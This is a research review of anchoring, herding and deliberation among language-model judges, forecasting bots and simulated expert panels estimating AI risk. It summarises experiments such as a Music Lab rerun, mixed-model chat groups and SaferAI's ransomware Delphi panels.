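Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models questions and followed each with four neutral requests, such as to explain the reasons for the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not change significantly. The study used only 15 questions per model in this condition. Its measurements may also be unreliable, because the gap between Gemini's confidence and its accuracy almost disappeared when it answered the same question repeatedly in separate conversations, even though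 it could not learn from one conversation to the next.

In working pipelines, the text changes between rounds, so anchoring is harder to detect. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) followed 147 projects through three rounds of grading. Scores rose for 105 of them in the second round, and only 16 ended below their first score. Evidently a project's score can rise after a low first grade, but it could still have risen less than the improvements deserved. Six other models also graded the first and last versions. If the regular grader was anchoring, its scores should have risen less than theirs.

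*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an exam system that builds up its grade turn by turn as a student answers. When a different model graded 40 complete transcripts from scratch, its grade exactly matched the system's in only 35% of cases. The paper notes that the regrading changed both the model and the method, so the disagreement does not show that the system had anchored on its earlier impressions.

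### When an earlier score is evidence

A genuine earlier score may deserve considerable weight, unlike the random scores in the main experiment, which deserved none. Model judges are inconsistent, so the first and second scores each add information. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored the same 312 outputs three times and gave the same score each time for only 69% of them.

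If two scores of the same text have independent random errors of equal size, the best estimate is their average, so a judge that sees the first score should give it a weight of one half. GPT-4.1's weight of 0.27 would then be too small. But in a revision pipeline, the earlier score is for an earlier draft, and the weight it should get depends on how much the draft has improved. The judges in the experiment saw neither the old draft nor the reasons for its score.

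It is hard to say how much weight on an earlier label is too much, as the messages from the marketing system show. Without the earlier labels, GPT-4.1 classified 215 of the 441 messages correctly, and the older classifier that produced those labels got 219 right. The labels were therefore about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own judgment, so a sensible judge would have taken them seriously.

The experiment could only find harm, because every label it supplied was wrong. In normal use, half of them would have been right. GPT-4.1 corrected 23 fewer of the older classifier's errors when it saw the wrong labels. Without labels, it also misclassified 52 messages that the older classifier had got right. If correct labels had prevented at least 23 of those mistakes and caused no new ones, showing the labels would not have reduced GPT-4.1's overall accuracy. The experiment did not test whether correct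 labels would have this effect.

Earlier scores are less useful when they share a systematic error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two essay-grading models could agree equally well with the human ranking while their scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Averaging repeated scores from one judge made the result more stable but no more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing the judge model can change the ranking of items as well as the general severity of the scores, so adding a fixed correction to the old scores may not make them comparable with the new ones.

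Scores also depend on prompt details unrelated to quality. In Li, Dou and colleagues' *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), listing the scoring guide from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores. Some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

Developers sometimes deliberately put a scored example into the prompt. The method in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) shows the judge a different answer from the same category with its score, so that the judge applies the scale more consistently. This is reasonable, but it can have large effects. When Li and colleagues added a model answer labelled "5", almost half of GPT-4o's scores changed. Part of the change may have been an improvement, because the comparison prompt had no model answer.

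A judge can also give too much weight to an earlier answer because the answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) found that models became less overconfident when the prompt presented their answer as the user's. The content was the same, so the extra confidence could not have come from better evidence.

None of these experiments asked models to rate AI risk. The threshold-like pattern may not carry over to probability estimates, which have no pass mark, but it could affect a model that repeatedly decides whether an AI system meets a safety standard. The more dangerous mistake there would be to accept a wrong earlier finding that the system was safe. The main experiment provides no evidence about this because all its prior scores were failing ones. The marketing messages provide a little, because the 219 that the older classifier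 had got right were all drifting or prohibited, and about half of the wrong labels supplied for them were probably "compliant". The researchers did not report how often GPT-4.1 accepted that label.

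## Herding and deliberation among groups of models

When several models assess the same items and can see one another's answers, each answer acts as an earlier score for the next model. A mistake by the first few models can then spread to the rest, or the others can catch it. Experiments have found both. In long sequences where models saw only running totals, their choices drifted far from those the same models made alone, while small groups of different models became more accurate through discussion.

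### Songs with a running count

The drift appeared in a rerun of the Music Lab, an online market in which people could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Hashemi and colleagues replaced the visitors with language models and used 48 new songs from a music generator, so the songs could not have appeared in the models' training data. The models received titles and lyrics but no sound.

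Each agent (one run of a model with its own persona) saw the 48 titles and picked four songs. It then read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

The researchers tested 13 models and ran 17 "worlds" for each, with all recommendation counts starting at zero. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. Eight worlds had weak influence, and the 720 agents in each saw the counts next to titles in random order. Another eight had strong influence, and the 720 agents in each saw the counts with the most recommended titles at the top. The experiment used 168,480 agents in all, and every agent in a world ran on the same base model.

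Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. Divergence compares the songs' shares of all recommendations in an influence world with their shares in the independent world:

*D* = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log(*p*<sub>*i*</sub> / *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is song *i*'s share under influence and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> its share when agents chose independently. Unpredictability is the difference between a song's shares in two influence worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs.

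Suppose there are only two songs, and agents who choose independently split evenly between them. If one song takes 90% in all eight influence worlds, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms) but the unpredictability is zero, because the counts pushed every world the same way. If that song takes 90% in four worlds and 10% in the other four, the divergence is still 0.37, but the unpredictability is 46 percentage points, because luck in the early choices decided which song won in each world.

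The counts shifted all 13 models' choices. Divergence averaged about nine times that of the Music Lab's human visitors under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The eight models that do not reason at length before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence, and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Those eight were also more than twice as unpredictable as people. The reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people on average, and under strong influence three of them were slightly more predictable than people. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning, it mentioned the songs' popularity every time.

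The researchers also checked whether later choices followed the choices of the first 30 agents or the songs' own appeal. The table gives the correlations for people and for the two models at the extremes of the study.

| Who chose | Influence | Correlation of popularity with independent choices | Correlation of later choices with the first 30 agents' |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.740 | 0.316 |
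| People | Strong | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | Weak | 0.885 | 0.823 |
| GPT-5 | Strong | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Weak | 0.305 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Strong | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Early and late agents share their model's preferences, so their choices would be correlated even if they couldn't see the counts. A better sign of influence is how far the last column exceeds the one before it. The last column was higher for all 13 models under strong influence and for 12 under weak influence. With Gemma 3 4B and a sorted list, the 690 later agents in each world almost exactly reproduced the ranking that the first 30 happened to set.

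People in the Music Lab slowly corrected such accidents in 15 of its 16 influence worlds. Between the first and second halves of the downloads, the average correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Reasoning models herded less but did not reliably correct themselves. A longer run might have shown some correction.

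Errors are hard to correct in this design because an agent can judge only the songs it picks, and it picks them from titles and counts. A good song that the first agents overlook may never get another reading. When the researchers let agents pick 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability both fell, though the main patterns remained.

The comparison with people is loose. People listened to different songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and sampled as many as they liked. People also tended to pick from the top of any list, which most of the models did not, so they may have been responding partly to position when the list was sorted. Hashemi and colleagues therefore think they are more likely to have understated the difference between models and people than overstated it, but only a matched experiment with people could settle this.

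The experiment also had no right answers, so it shows that the counts made the outcome depend on luck, but not whether they would make risk estimates less accurate. In risk assessment, the closest equivalent would be a long list of possible hazards from which each model picks a few to examine, with a tally of how many earlier models had flagged each one. The first models' choices might then determine which hazards get examined.

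More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a general capability index was −0.85 under strong influence. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any in the study, so they may herd less on a task this simple.

### Three models in a chat room

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues adapted the Buenos Aires experiment, in which small groups of people talked until they agreed on an answer. They used three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone and wrote a short justification. The three were then told to try to reach a consensus, and exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds. In most of the studies, each model then gave a final private answer, which could be its first answer, the consensus or anything else.

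In one study, models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar in each of 14 photographs, with true counts ranging from 38 to 589. The squared error of the logarithm was 0.195 for the average of a group's three first answers and 0.164 for its consensus, so the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. The typical error of individual models also fell, from a factor of about 3.0 before the conversation to 2.5 in their private answers afterwards.

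Another study used 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had accepted half as talks and rejected the rest. The models rated each paper from 1 to 10 without being told the verdict, though some papers may have been in their training data. The ratings that groups agreed on predicted the verdicts better than the averages of their members' first ratings.

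For 82 of the 100 papers, the private ratings after the conversation exactly matched the consensus. Accuracy had improved, so this is not clear evidence of herding. But treating three identical private ratings as three opinions would count one opinion three times. People in the gymnastics experiment also kept their agreement after the feedback stopped, though less completely.

The models also predicted the winners of 12 groups and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. The combined forecasts from groups of models were more accurate than the combined independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events. They were statistically indistinguishable from the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, even though the models could not search the web and their training had ended before the tournament draw. But there were only 44 events, and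 the market's favourite won 35 of them, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

In a further study, conversation made the groups' safety ratings of AI agents' behaviour more accurate too.

Some of the paper's comparisons look far more certain than they are because the paper counts thousands of random resamples of the same answers as new evidence. The comparisons within each group and each event are more reliable, and they show consistent but mostly small gains.

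### Copies of one model

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the jar study with groups of three copies of the same model, and also had the copies discuss 20 of the papers. None of the three models did significantly better when its copies talked to each other than when the researchers averaged its independent answers.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, found the same difference with stronger models and real forecasting questions. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Groups of three models made forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and revised their own forecasts once. Mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other groups contained three copies of one of these models. In some groups every model received the same background information, and in others each received a different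 part of it.

They scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.693.

| Models | Information | Before | After | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
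| Same | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Same | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

The one significant improvement, of 0.020, is about the same as raising the probability assigned to the right answer from 60.6% to 61.8%. It would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests. The case for mixed groups rests more on the agreement between this study and the work on jars and papers than on any one of these studies alone.

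The reason mixed groups gain is less clear. Different models may notice different things, while copies of one model may repeat its mistakes to each other. But the weaker models in a mixed group may also adopt the strongest model's answers, which copies cannot do because none is stronger than the others. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that the best single model often beat the mixed group. Gemini's independent answers were more accurate than the groups' consensus on the jars and the World Cup, and Claude's were more accurate on the papers.

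An organiser who knew the best model in advance could therefore use it alone. But the rankings changed from task to task, and Gemini was the weakest of the three on the papers. For a question such as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, an organiser has no past results for judging which model to trust, so a mixed group is a reasonable precaution.

### The same evidence or different evidence

Copies of one model can still differ if they read different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested this on 250 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, with up to 20 documents for each. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini all read the most relevant half of the documents, and the researchers divided the other half among them. Each copy made a forecast, shared its arguments and the documents it cited but not its probability, and then forecast again.

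The researchers explain why this should help with a simple model of errors. Suppose each agent's error is a mixture of one error from the shared documents, with weight *ρ*, and another from its private documents, with weight 1 − *ρ*. If these errors are independent of one another and equally large, the correlation between two agents' errors is

*c* = *ρ*² / (*ρ*² + (1 − *ρ*)²)

It is 1 if the agents share everything, 0.5 if *ρ* is one half, and 0 if they share nothing.

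The correlation determines how much a group gains from its size. Averaging *n* forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones would. At a correlation of 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent agents, and a thousand are equivalent to less than two. At a correlation of 1, adding agents does not reduce random error at all. Copies of one model also tend to interpret information in the same way, so their errors will be more closely correlated than the formula for *c* implies.

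Li and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see which parts mattered. The Brier score they used runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. A forecaster who gave every question a probability of 23.2%, the share of questions that turned out "yes", would have scored 0.1782.

| Documents | What the agents exchanged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Partly different | Cited arguments | 0.1647 |
| Partly different | Probabilities only | 0.1687 |
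| Partly different | Nothing | 0.1698 |
| All the same | Cited arguments | 0.1649 |
| All the same | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 |

Groups whose agents read the same documents and saw one another's probabilities did significantly worse than the full method, and slightly worse than a constant forecast of 23.2%. After one exchange, disagreement within these groups fell by about three quarters, and the agents' errors were almost perfectly correlated. On one question, all three agents relied on the same misleading document and agreed on a forecast about 68 percentage points off. When the agents had partly different documents, one of them kept an independent view and persuaded the others, and the error was about 26 points.

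In the researchers' own table, agents that read the same documents did just as well as the full method if they exchanged arguments without probabilities. This suggests a different explanation from the researchers', who attribute most of the gain to the different documents. On these questions, the damage came from combining identical documents with visible probabilities, and removing either prevented most of it.

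The results differed on a second set of 231 questions, where hiding the probabilities from agents with identical documents barely helped, lowering the score from 0.2433 to 0.2426. Giving the agents partly different documents lowered it to 0.2212, so splitting the evidence helped on both sets.

Schneider and Schramm's clones with split information did not improve, which seems to contradict this result, but they had little useful information to pool. The information came from a model's summaries of Metaculus comments, and models that received it were not significantly more accurate than models that did not, even before they saw anyone else's forecast.

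Differences between models and differences in evidence may partly substitute for each other. In Schneider and Schramm's study, mixed groups improved even though everyone had the same information. In Li and colleagues' study, copies of one model forecast better when they read different documents. Groups with neither kind of difference did not improve in Schneider and Schramm's study or on the jars and papers. This agrees with a theoretical result by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, that expected accuracy stays the same from round to round in a simple model of debate among agents with identical inputs. But in Li and colleagues' own tests, such groups scored better than the best single-agent method (0.1815 compared with 0.1937), even when the agents saw one another's probabilities.

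### What the models pass on

The agents in the music experiment were copies of one model, and they passed on only the number of recommendations for each song. If 300 agents recommended a song but most of them were following the first 30, the total contains little more information than the first 30 choices did. An agent that sees only the total cannot tell that this happened, so the 300 recommendations look like strong evidence. If it could read why earlier agents had recommended the song, it might notice that they had all given the same weak reason.

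Sharing bare numbers can still help. In the jar study, models that saw the other two members' estimates without talking became more accurate, though less so than models that talked. Those estimates were independent first-round answers, so each one added information. The models that talked also had several more turns to think about the photograph, which may explain some of their advantage.

The size and arrangement of the group matter too. In the music experiment, an early accident could affect hundreds of later agents. In a chat room of three, a mistake can mislead only that room's members, and it had limited weight when the researchers averaged several separate rooms. Nobody has yet rerun the music experiment with a mixture of models or with reasons attached to the recommendations, so it is unclear which change would do most to stop the cascades.

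Exchanging reasons can also spread mistakes. Among the earlier studies that Hashemi and colleagues review, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that models were easier to mislead than to correct. Harmful changes when peers agreed on a wrong answer outnumbered helpful changes when peers agreed on a right one. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents assess misinformation. Agents with more connections to one another converged faster but ran a greater risk of confidently agreeing on something false.

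The review also describes a test closer to repeated scoring, in which Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents rate a film in turn. The agents could see the average of the earlier ratings, and later ratings stayed near that average. Showing a running average to several models rating the same risk could create the same problem.

### AI forecasters that match the best humans

Shared errors matter more now that people have good reason to rely on models' forecasts. By late 2026, AI forecasters matched top human forecasters on standard questions, such as whether an event will happen by a given date. In tournaments on Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI bots competes with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer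 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition open to people. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced a similar result on its own test in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in that comparison had made their predictions in 2024. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where bots and professionals answer the same questions in the same season and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts.

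Adding more bots to a team does not always improve its forecasts. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of ten. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots had all done about equally well, and larger teams did worse. This is probably mainly because most of the additional bots were weaker, though Metaculus did not measure how correlated their errors were. Even so, the result suggests that a large number of AI forecasts is not necessarily a large amount of evidence.

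ForecastBench shows many AI forecasters the same prediction market price for about half of its questions. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found that some systems stayed within half a percentage point of the market price on a large share of these questions, 67% in one case. Dominus notes that a system can come close to the price without copying it, since both may reflect the same facts.

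Even when the models rely on the price, they may not be herding in the sense of giving it too much weight. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. On average, their adjustments made the forecasts worse, much as football voters lost accuracy by paying too little attention to the poll. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given.

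Forecasters who rely on a good market price become more accurate individually but less independent as a group. If the market is wrong, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will add little information beyond the price. No market price of comparable quality exists for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Models asked to estimate that chance may start instead from published expert medians, which nobody has shown to be accurate.

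AI systems also do not yet do as well on some of the questions that matter for AI risk as they do on standard questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Many questions about AI risk are conditional, including those that ask panelists to assume slow or rapid progress. Experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

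Forecasts of AI progress are another weak spot, where people and models have erred in the same direction. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI solved one in September. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so one miss is weak evidence, but Alexander says that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. Checking the human forecast against the AI forecast would have shown that they agreed and given no warning that both were too low.

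## Delphi panels on AI risk, human and simulated

Regulators have begun to ask for estimates of AI risk that nobody will be able to check for years. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what it means.

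*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks. A much smaller study by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which builds quantitative models of AI risk, is more useful for studying anchoring and herding. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors in a ransomware risk model over two rounds, and two panels of simulated experts later did the same.

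### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used a form of Delphi called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts make estimates before and after a group discussion, and the organisers combine only the second set.

For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. She might guess 40%, with a range of 30% to 60% and 80% confidence in that range. The protocol's designers intend this format to reduce overconfidence.

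SaferAI combines the answers by turning each expert's estimates into probability distributions and calculating the total risk many times, each time picking one expert at random and using only that expert's distributions. The final result therefore reflects disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert's estimates imply annual losses of $10 million and another's imply $100 million. If the second expert lowers hers to $20 million after the discussion, the published range will shrink, whether she learned something or only deferred to others.

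Organisers usually expect estimates to move closer together. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), which describes a similar protocol, says that differences should shrink as experts consider one another's reasons. It says the process typically stops after a fixed number of rounds or when nobody changes their answer. But experts may stop changing their answers either because they have taken in all the evidence or because they are all anchored on their earlier numbers.

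### How sure the nine experts were

One expert gave an estimate only a third as large as the baseline value that SaferAI supplied for a world without AI assistance, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of AI capability. This expert may have anchored on the first answer, or may have concluded after some thought that better AI would make no difference.

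The researchers also checked whether experts were less certain when their estimates were far from the group's. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the plausible range and the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. A correlation of 1 would mean the expert's ranges always widened with that distance, and one near 0 would mean the two were unrelated. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

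Some experts evidently took little account of their colleagues' disagreement with them. This may be stubbornness, but an expert who knows something the others don't can reasonably be both far from the group and confident. A high score doesn't prove good judgment either, because an expert who copied the group's mean and gave a narrow range would also score well. The units may also have raised the scores. If the calculation mixed dollar amounts with probabilities, the dollar amounts would have had both the widest ranges and the largest distances, even for an expert who ignored the group.

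### Simulated experts who answered once

Murray and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the questions, using five personas. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%.

These differences compound because the risk model multiplies its factors. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each half the human figure, the total risk is an eighth of the human figure. In some of SaferAI's results, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

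The simulated experts may have stayed too close to the baseline values in their prompts, but they may also have had good reason to be cautious. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that they were more doubtful than people about how useful an AI system would be to attackers if it could solve every task in a set of security puzzles. That doubt is reasonable, because puzzles are an imperfect guide to real attacks. SaferAI could have told the two explanations apart by giving some of the simulated experts a different baseline.

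The five personas also agreed with one another more closely than the nine people did. Herding cannot explain this, because the personas answered only once and never saw one another's estimates. SaferAI tried a second round in early experiments but dropped it because it did not significantly change the quality of the estimates. The closer agreement probably comes from the personas' shared base model, although Murray and colleagues note that it could also be genuine agreement about the evidence.

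The simulated experts were less consistent than the human experts across levels of AI capability. They sometimes estimated that a more capable system would help attackers less, even though, according to the prompt, it could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts saw all five levels together, so they could compare their answers for adjacent levels.

### The same questions over two rounds

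Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's study with a second round, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each panel had five personas with the same base model. After the first round, a model acting as mediator summarised the estimates and reasons without recommending a value, and each persona then confirmed or revised its estimates. The table gives the researchers' measure of the spread within each panel, where lower numbers mean closer agreement.

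| Panel | First round | Second round | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 personas | 0.49 | 0.19 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 personas | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

Even after their discussion, the human panelists disagreed more than either simulated panel had at the start. The GPT-5.1 personas converged least, but they had hardly disagreed to begin with. How much disagreement falls is therefore a poor measure of a panel's tendency to herd.

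The simulated experts paid attention to the feedback. Lorenz and Fritz had another model sort 1,862 written reasons from the three panels by the kinds of argument they contained. Across both rounds, 50% of the reasons from Opus 4.1 and 46% of those from GPT-5.1 mentioned the panel's average or feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human experts'. The first round had no feedback to mention, so nearly every second-round reason from the simulated experts must have mentioned it. The human experts had discussed their estimates aloud and may have seen no need to mention the feedback in writing.

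GPT-5.1 mentioned the feedback almost as often as Opus 4.1 but changed its estimates much less, so a model can mention the feedback without following it closely. In general, the written reasons were a poor guide to the estimates. After Lorenz and Fritz accounted for the panel and the question, the kinds of argument in the reasons explained only another 1.8% of the variation in the estimates.

Panelists' answers became more alike, but nobody knows the right answers to these questions, so this does not show that the panelists became more accurate. The human experts may have cleared up misunderstandings, learned from one another's evidence or given in to the majority.

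### Personas, base models and separate human panels

Among simulated experts, feedback reduced the differences between personas much more than those between base models. The differences between personas fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, while those between base models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4.

This is because personas received estimates only from others with the same base model, so the feedback to a GPT-5.1 persona did not include Opus 4.1's estimates. Someone who looked at only one panel's second round would see almost complete agreement and no sign that another model's estimates differed.

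The two models' panels disagreed especially widely about the number of attackers, for which the baseline was 10. For the most capable AI, the first-round mean was 27 for GPT-5.1 and 176 for Opus 4.1. The second-round medians were 27 and 175, so the gap stayed about as wide as before. The human experts' second-round median was 30. Both models cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement, so their stated reasons did not explain why Opus 4.1's estimates were so much higher.

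Lorenz and Fritz also tested how much the personas mattered, using questions from an earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. When they replaced five different security specialist personas with five identical superforecasters, the panel's estimates changed by an average of 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Giving one model five job descriptions evidently does not produce five independent opinions. A panel with several base models might do better, since mixed groups of models have gained more from discussion than copies of one model, but this experiment did not test such a panel.

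Separate groups of people can disagree even more. In that earlier study, two human panels estimated the chance that attackers would succeed with help from AI systems at five levels of capability. Both panels received the same baseline of 25%, but their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Neither panel could have discovered this gap from its own discussions.

GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first human panel's by an average of 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have differed from the second panel's by at least 16.6 − 5.0 = 11.6 points on average. Lorenz and Fritz point out that a model need not match either panel exactly, since the human panels disagree too. But a comparison with only one panel could have made the same model look either very accurate or quite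 poor, depending on which panel was used.

### A baseline that most simulated experts misread

A badly worded question in the ransomware study showed how much the simulated experts depended on their baseline. They had to estimate the average ransom at each level of AI capability. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted the average among victims who paid, so the right baseline was $550,000. But the wording could also mean the average across all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing, which would be 0.3 × $550,000, or $165,000.

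The human experts used $550,000, while four of the five personas in each simulated panel started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas gave estimates within 6% of $550,000 for the least capable AI. The table gives the median first-round estimates.

| Panel | Wording | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Original | $550,000 | $750,000 |
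| GPT-5.1 | Original | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | Reworded | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Opus 4.1 | Original | $175,000 | $575,000 |
| Opus 4.1 | Reworded | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

Choosing $165,000 was a reasonable response to an ambiguous question, so it is not clear evidence of anchoring, but it had a large effect on the answers. For the most capable AI, GPT-5.1's median was 3.2 times as high after the rewording, and the baseline was 3.3 times as high. GPT-5.1 seems to have applied about the same percentage increase to either baseline. If so, an error in the baseline would cause a nearly proportional error in the estimate. Opus 4.1's median for the same level was only 1.7 times as high, so it depended less on the baseline there.

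The same misreading might explain some of SaferAI's results. A simulated expert who started from $165,000 where people started from $550,000 would be exactly 70% too low, the largest gap Murray and colleagues reported for quantities. The match may be a coincidence, since the 70% covers several quantities and a different model.

The second round made the mistake worse in one panel. The only Opus 4.1 persona that had started from the right baseline estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI. The mediator reported that estimates ranged from $170,000 to $575,000, with a mean of $254,000, and remarked that one expert was notably higher than the rest. The persona cut its estimate to $275,000, more than nine tenths of the way to the mean, because it was "an outlier on the high side".

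This is probably the clearest case of herding in either study. The persona cited no new evidence about ransoms, only its distance from the others. The other four personas' agreement was weak evidence, because they were copies of the same model and had read the question in the same way. If those four kept their first estimates, the panel's mean fell from $254,000 to $194,000 and the range of its estimates shrank from $405,000 to $105,000. The panel would have looked much more certain, even though its mean had moved further from the right baseline.

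The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its estimate. It correctly suspected that some of the others had confused the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. This left its panel with a wider spread but preserved the correct reading. One case per model is not enough to show that GPT-5.1 is less prone to herding.

Exchanging reasons did not help the Opus 4.1 panel because the personas left the $165,000 baseline out of their written reasons, which mentioned only modest improvements from AI. They had calculated or named the baseline only in their reasoning traces, the working text that a model produces before its answer. The mediator therefore could not tell the outlier that the others were answering a different question. In a live discussion like SaferAI's, people can ask how others interpreted the question, although the human experts had not needed to on this one.

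### Panels that reward agreement and steadiness

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) built an earlier simulated panel with agreement as an explicit goal. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. The panel's 50 simulated experts all ran on GPT-4o mini and had roles such as economist and policy analyst. They gave probabilities for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points.

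The researchers then gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed less between rounds. An expert whose answers had a standard deviation of 2 points counted five times as much as one with a standard deviation of 10. This makes some sense for a model run at a high temperature, as here, because many of its changes will be random. But the rule also rewards anchoring, because it favours an expert who ignores good evidence over one who learns from it.

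Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Forecasts tended to be wrong more often when the simulated experts disagreed more, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Such a link can help an organiser guess which questions are hard. But, like the weak link Dalkey found among people, it does not mean that pushing a panel to agree will improve its answer.

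Lorenz and Fritz also tested their method on known values by having their panels estimate how well various AI systems had done on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. The correlation between the estimates and the real results was between 0.91 and 0.98. The panels could see other systems' results, and one persona explained its estimate by placing a system between a weaker and a stronger one. This is a sensible use of the numbers in a prompt. The panels had no such comparisons for the ransomware questions, because nobody has measured how many attackers there will be once AI reaches a given level.

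Barrett and colleagues then used their panel on questions without known answers, asking how likely it was that each of eight doubts about a safety case was justified. One doubt was that serious attacks might stay secret, and another was that developers would be reluctant to shut a system down. Over ten full runs, the estimates for each doubt had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The researchers present this consistency as a benefit, but a model can make the same mistake in every run. Seven of the eight averages were between 62% and 73%, although the doubts concerned quite different things. The doubts may be about equally likely to be justified, or the model may tend to choose a number in that range when it has little evidence.

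## Ways to reduce the effect, and how well they are tested

Organisers can prevent anchoring and herding by controlling what assessors see, or try to correct for them afterwards. Prevention is usually safer, because a correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how strong the bias was.

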